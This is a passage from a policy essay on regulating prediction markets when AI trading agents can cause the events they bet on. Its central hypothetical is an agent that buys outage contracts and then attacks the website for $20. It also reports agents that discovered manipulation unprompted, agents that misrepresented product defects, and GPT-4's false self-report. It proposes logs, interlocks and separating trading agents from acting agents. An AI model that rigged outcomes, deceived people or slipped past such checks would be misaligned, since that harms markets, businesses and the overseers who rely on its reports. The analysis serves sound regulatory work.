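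The rule also suits life insurance better than an exchange. Since *Dalby*, an English life policy has needed an insurable interest only on the day it begins. On an exchange, an agent can buy a contract and resell it within a minute, and the shop could lose its interest by moving to another website while its agent still held the contracts. An exchange would therefore have to check for an interest at settlement as well.

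The 1774 Act's cap on payouts is a better fit because, unlike the other old rules, it works however small c is. If the shop would lose $2,000 from an outage and can collect at most $2,000, the operator's gain from an attack, (q − L) × d, is at most zero, even if the attack is free.

But the cap relies on whoever decides also bearing the loss. An agent scored only on the trading account would count the $2,000 payout and ignore the $2,000 of lost sales. The operator can correct this by scoring the agent on the shop's overall results and insuring less than the full loss. If the shop insures only $1,500 of the $2,000, an attack costs the shop $400 on average, and the agent has a reason not to attack the site.

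Kalshi's proposal for election contracts included a similar cap. According to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), a US non-profit, an investor could hold up to $100 million only if Kalshi decided that the investor had justified an economic need. Kalshi's method for deciding was confidential. An exchange could apply such a cap openly by letting traders with a documented loss hold large positions up to the size of that loss and limiting everyone else to small ones.

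### The consent of the person concerned

A consent rule for event contracts, like the one for American employers who insure their workers' lives, would require the exchange to get the company's consent before listing a contract on its website. Few companies would agree, so the example would rarely arise, whether a person or an AI agent was trading.

The CFTC's staff has moved slightly in this direction on sports contracts. In March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb, it encouraged exchanges to talk to leagues before listing contracts on their games and to explain whether a contract fits the league's integrity standards. A week later the agency and Major League Baseball signed an agreement to share information.

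Requiring consent works badly for public events. Nobody can consent on behalf of an electorate, and a company with a veto could block a contract on whether a regulator will fine it. The requirement works best for small private targets, which are also the easiest for an agent to attack.

### Barred subjects and barred traders

The special rule's list of subjects does little to address trading by AI agents. It covers wars, which an agent can hardly affect, but not ordinary commercial events such as a website failure, over which an agent has a good deal of influence. The contracts most exposed to agents are on mundane events that are easy to change and that few people watch.

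The staff came closer to addressing this problem in their March advisory, which asked exchanges to look harder at contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group. An exchange could also write the contract so that an outage caused by an attack does not count. Somebody would then have to establish the cause, which could be hard because a flood of fake visitors can look like traffic from a successful advertising campaign.

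Bans on insider trading depend on a duty of trust, and an operator who owes that duty still owes it when software does the trading. An agent with access to a firm's email could read about a merger and trade on it without anyone noticing. *Artificial Insider* (2026), in the American Criminal Law Review's online edition, argues that brokers and investment advisers have adopted AI systems hastily despite new insider-trading risks of this kind.

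The exchange that proposed film futures in 2010 required studios to separate their trading staff from colleagues with inside information. This separation may work better for AI agents than for people, because colleagues can still talk to each other, whereas an operator can deny a trading agent any access to the mailbox and check the access records later.

The ban would still not stop the attack on the website, because the agent's only secret is its own plan, which no one shared with it in confidence.

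### Limits on position size

Under the Iowa market's $500 limit, a trader could buy 5,000 contracts at 10 cents and gain $4,000 from the attack. That is less than the $10,020 the attack would cost a person, but 200 times the $20 it would cost the agent. To stop the agent, the exchange would have to cap holdings at 25 contracts, or $2.50, which is too little for a useful market. IATP argued that one position of $25,000, or even several, was unlikely to affect the data behind a contract. That is reasonable for data such as national statistics, but not for a website that anyone can take offline for $20.

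Multiple accounts weaken the limit further. With three accounts at the Iowa limit, one operator could hold 15,000 contracts, enough to make the attack profitable even for a person who risks conviction. In its March consultation, the CFTC asked how exchanges should add up positions across similar contracts. Exchanges would also need to add up positions across every account and agent that an operator controls.

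A thin market is harder to get around by using several accounts, because each purchase raises the price whichever account makes it. An agent could instead repeat the attack in a hundred small markets for about $158,000 in total, but repetition also raises the risk of detection. If each attack has an independent 5 per cent chance of being detected, the chance that all hundred go undetected is 0.6 per cent. One detection would expose the other 99 attacks only if someone could link the accounts.

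### Names on file

On 23 November 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that will help with this. It is distantly related to the 1774 Act's requirement that a policy name the people who benefit. Exchanges will have to send the agency each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer by 9 a.m. every day (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*). The file must also name anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10 per cent financial interest in it.

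The new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova, but exchanges have 12 months from the rule's publication to begin sending the identity files. Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* says that when the agency proposed the rule in July, it hoped to use this information to detect insider trading, prevent people from trading with themselves to create false activity, and follow traders across exchanges that list similar contracts.

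The required details don't show whether a person or a program makes the trades. Twelve equal backers, with 8.3 per cent each, could all stay off the file. The file also can't show that an account holder lent their name to someone else, as the owners of investor-funded life policies often did. But an operator who runs twenty agents from accounts in the same name, or with the same major backer, will be much easier to spot.

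The agency also uses AI to look for suspicious trading. Its chairman, Michael Selig, described tools that flag possible manipulation and help staff decide whom to investigate or subpoena, according to Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026). Such a tool could flag, for example, a buyer who repeatedly picks up cheap contracts hours before a website fails. But when few traders cheat, even an accurate tool would mostly flag honest ones. If 10 of 10,000 winning accounts cheated, and the tool caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 109 accounts, about 100 of them honest.

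Investigators also can't tell from the trading data who attacked the website. They need records from the company, its internet provider or the operator's own computers.

### "Beyond the control of the parties"

US commodities law contains a phrase that seems to fit this problem. The definition of an "excluded commodity" in section 1a(19) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC's June proposal quotes, includes an event that is "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract, agreement ..." and has a financial, commercial or economic consequence. The law firm Steptoe (2023) notes that requests to clarify this phrase prompted the agency's 2008 consultation.

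An operator is a party to the contract, and what its agent can do is presumably within the operator's power. But raising the chance of an outage from 10 to 90 per cent may count as influence rather than control. It is also unclear whether "the parties" means both sides together or either one. A neighbouring clause excludes economic indexes within the control of "any party", so a lawyer could argue that Congress would have used the same words here if it had meant either one.

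The parties also change with every trade. A person with no control over the website may sell the contract to an agent that can control it. An exchange has to classify the contract before it knows who will trade it.

Even if an agent's abilities did break the condition, the law, read literally, would perversely make the most easily rigged contracts harder to ban under the special rule. The condition is part of the definition of an excluded commodity and does not itself prohibit anything. The special rule, which lets the CFTC bar contracts as contrary to the public interest, applies only to contracts in excluded commodities, so it might not cover a contract on an event that a trader controls. That contract could still be a swap, the legal category that covers most event contracts, because the definition of a swap has no such condition. A court would probably look for a way around the literal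 reading.

A more useful rule requires exchanges to list only contracts, on any subject, that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". If the agency doubts an exchange's certification that a contract complies, it can suspend the listing while it pursues a case for false certification or seeks to change the terms, and it can also sue the exchange. An exchange that took the rule seriously would have to consider both what a human trader would risk and what a trader with a capable agent could do for $20.

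### Who answers for the agent

Rules against fraud and manipulation generally require scienter, a guilty state of mind. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers recklessness as well as deliberate deception, but recklessness is also a state of mind. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law*, the lawyer Joe Hall says manipulation law has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) cites studies in which AI agents discovered manipulative and collusive strategies without human direction. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that in those cases there may be no individual who formed the intent the law requires.

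Attributing intent to the software would not solve the problem. Forkast's *Who is the defendant when an AI agent acts autonomously* reports on a May 2026 New York University study in which agents in commercial simulations misrepresented product defects and invented company policies without being instructed to. Forkast concludes from the agents' written reasoning that they were "developing internal intent". That is a strong claim to base on text produced by a program, and even if it were right, a court could not imprison the program.

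The software may contain more than one decision-maker. In the markets run by Galanis, a new copy of the model handled each round, and its only information about earlier rounds was the text it received. In an agent built this way, one copy could buy the contracts and another could launch the attack, with only a file of notes connecting them.

Courts will therefore look for intent among the people involved. An operator who orders an agent to attack a website is guilty in the ordinary way, having used the agent as a tool. An operator who learns that an agent attacked a site last week and leaves the agent running is probably reckless. It is much harder to judge an operator who gives an agent money, the ability to run code and an instruction to maximise profit, and never thinks about websites.

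*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses indirect intent, an idea it traces to Jeremy Bentham, as a possible answer. Someone who expects harm as a side effect of their actions can be held to have intended it. The paper also notes that a designer may lack even indirect intent when the harm was reasonably foreseeable. After the incidents of 2026, an operator who put no limits on such an agent would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. That makes a charge of recklessness plausible, but a conviction would still be difficult.

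Cline (2026), a legal scholar, proposed an "upstream scienter" test to the CFTC in a comment letter. The test would look for a guilty state of mind among the people who design and deploy the system. There is a risk of blaming whoever is nearest. *Operational Agency* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing an AI system's acts to responsible people, mentions the safety driver of an Uber autonomous test car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was supposed to be watching the road, but had not built the car's software.

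Responsibility is even harder to trace when one company makes the model, another sells the trading agent and a customer switches it on. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes systems in which separate agents handle data, strategy, orders and risk. Each agent can stay within its instructions while the system as a whole does something no one intended. According to LexBlog, US law also hasn't settled whether a firm that connects a customer's agent to the market counts as a broker, with a broker's duties.

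An older remedy does not depend on intent. In *Warnock v. Davis*, Justice Field took away the investors' profit from Grosser's death without finding that they had committed fraud. An exchange could similarly refuse to pay on any event that the holder's own software had caused. This alone would deter little, because with a 5 per cent chance of detection, losing the payout only reduces the average gain from the website attack from $1,600 to about $1,500.

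To make the attack unprofitable, a fine would have to exceed about $31,600, roughly twenty times the gain, and apply whether or not the operator was at fault. The usual objection to such strict liability, that it labels blameless people as wrongdoers, is strong against criminal convictions but weaker against civil fines, which a careful business can treat as a cost and insure against. Neither penalty would deter a hobbyist with no savings, so an exchange might require a deposit from anyone who connects an agent.

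### Labels, logs, limits and separation

The most modest proposal is to identify agents. A US bill, the AI AGENT Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find technical standards for authenticating agents when they deal with online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. If every order from an agent carried a label, an exchange could set lower limits for agents or keep them out of contracts on small companies. An operator who wanted to cheat would leave off the label, but that would be a deliberate lie by a person, which is much easier to prosecute than an agent's plan.

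Logs would help settle who did what. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that monitors independent of the agent keep records detailed enough to investigate a trade afterwards. An agent's own account may be false, as GPT-4's was in the Apollo Research experiment, so a log should record what the agent bought, which sites it contacted and whom it paid, as well as its explanations. Someone other than the operator should keep a copy, since an operator facing a large fine has a reason to delete the log.

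A log can't stop an attack, so other proposals add a check before the agent acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a program called a legal interlock, which compares each proposed act with what the agent may do and can block it or refer it to a person. It also saves each decision in a chain of records. In the example, the interlock could block any traffic to the company whose outage the agent has bet on. The evidence from Prediction Arena favours this approach, since limits set in code held there when written advice did not. But the check could miss a disguised attack, such as one bought from a stranger as "website testing".

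Trading firms already face similar duties. American and European rules on automated trading require limits on orders before they reach the market, a way to shut the system down, monitoring for manipulation and full records. These rules apply to firms and their orders, so they would not catch an agent that makes modest trades and also attacks a website. The European Union's AI Act adds little, since it has no separate category for agents and doesn't treat AI trading as high-risk, the lawyer Christiana Aristidou says in Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*. Aristidou expects that to change if the damage becomes large enough.

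The most promising proposal is to separate agents that trade from agents that take other actions. A trading agent could read, make estimates and place orders, but could not send messages, make payments or run code on the open internet. The models in Prediction Arena worked under roughly these conditions, so the restriction is practical. It would hinder an honest operator little, because forecasting a company's outage requires reading about the company but doesn't require contacting it. The restriction also brings d in the inequality close to zero, so the size of the position and the weakness of deterrence matter much less.

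An operator might still run a second agent, for marketing or software testing, whose work could affect events the first has bet on. The rule would therefore have to cover all of an operator's agents together and prohibit positions on anything they can easily influence. This is a better use of the idea behind "beyond the control of the parties", because it applies the test to the trader instead of the event.

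It also conflicts with the commercial appeal of agents, which is that one program can do many things. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects that in the near term financial firms will use AI mostly as supervised assistants and tightly limited modules. That seems likely for banks but less likely for individuals who run agents on crypto exchanges, where nobody checks what else an agent can do.

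### What defenders of agents reply

People have always been able to cause the events they bet on. Gamblers fixed the 1919 baseball World Series, and Brattle warns that event contracts could encourage similar behaviour. An agent is hardly better placed than a person to influence an election or a war, so the existing arguments apply unchanged to those events. Agents make more of a difference for small online events. In the example, an agent would be tempted to rig the event by a position one five-hundredth the size that would tempt a person, so contracts that were safe because nobody would bother to rig them may no longer be safe.

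A second reply is that strict rules will push agents offshore. This is more persuasive for agents than for people, because software can open a crypto wallet in seconds and doesn't have to move. Selig told WIRED that the CFTC is already looking for Americans who reach blocked markets by disguising their location. Rules on exchanges stop working when traders leave, but an agent's operator still lives under some country's laws, and attacking a website is a crime wherever the bet takes place. This favours putting the main duties on operators.

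Defenders also argue that agents will make prices more accurate. They may well be right, since teams of bots now forecast about as well as professionals. But an agent can improve a price just by reading and trading, so this argument doesn't justify letting it do anything else. Accuracy is also a poor test of whether a market is working properly. Once the agent has decided to attack the website, 90 cents is the correct price for the contract, so the agent makes the market more accurate by buying up to that price.

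The conflict is sharper if someone uses the prices to make decisions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm about certain decision markets, in which prices determine what an organisation does. A trader who knows everything and has no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by getting the organisation to choose a worse option. Such a trader needs access only to the market, so separating trading from acting would not prevent this.
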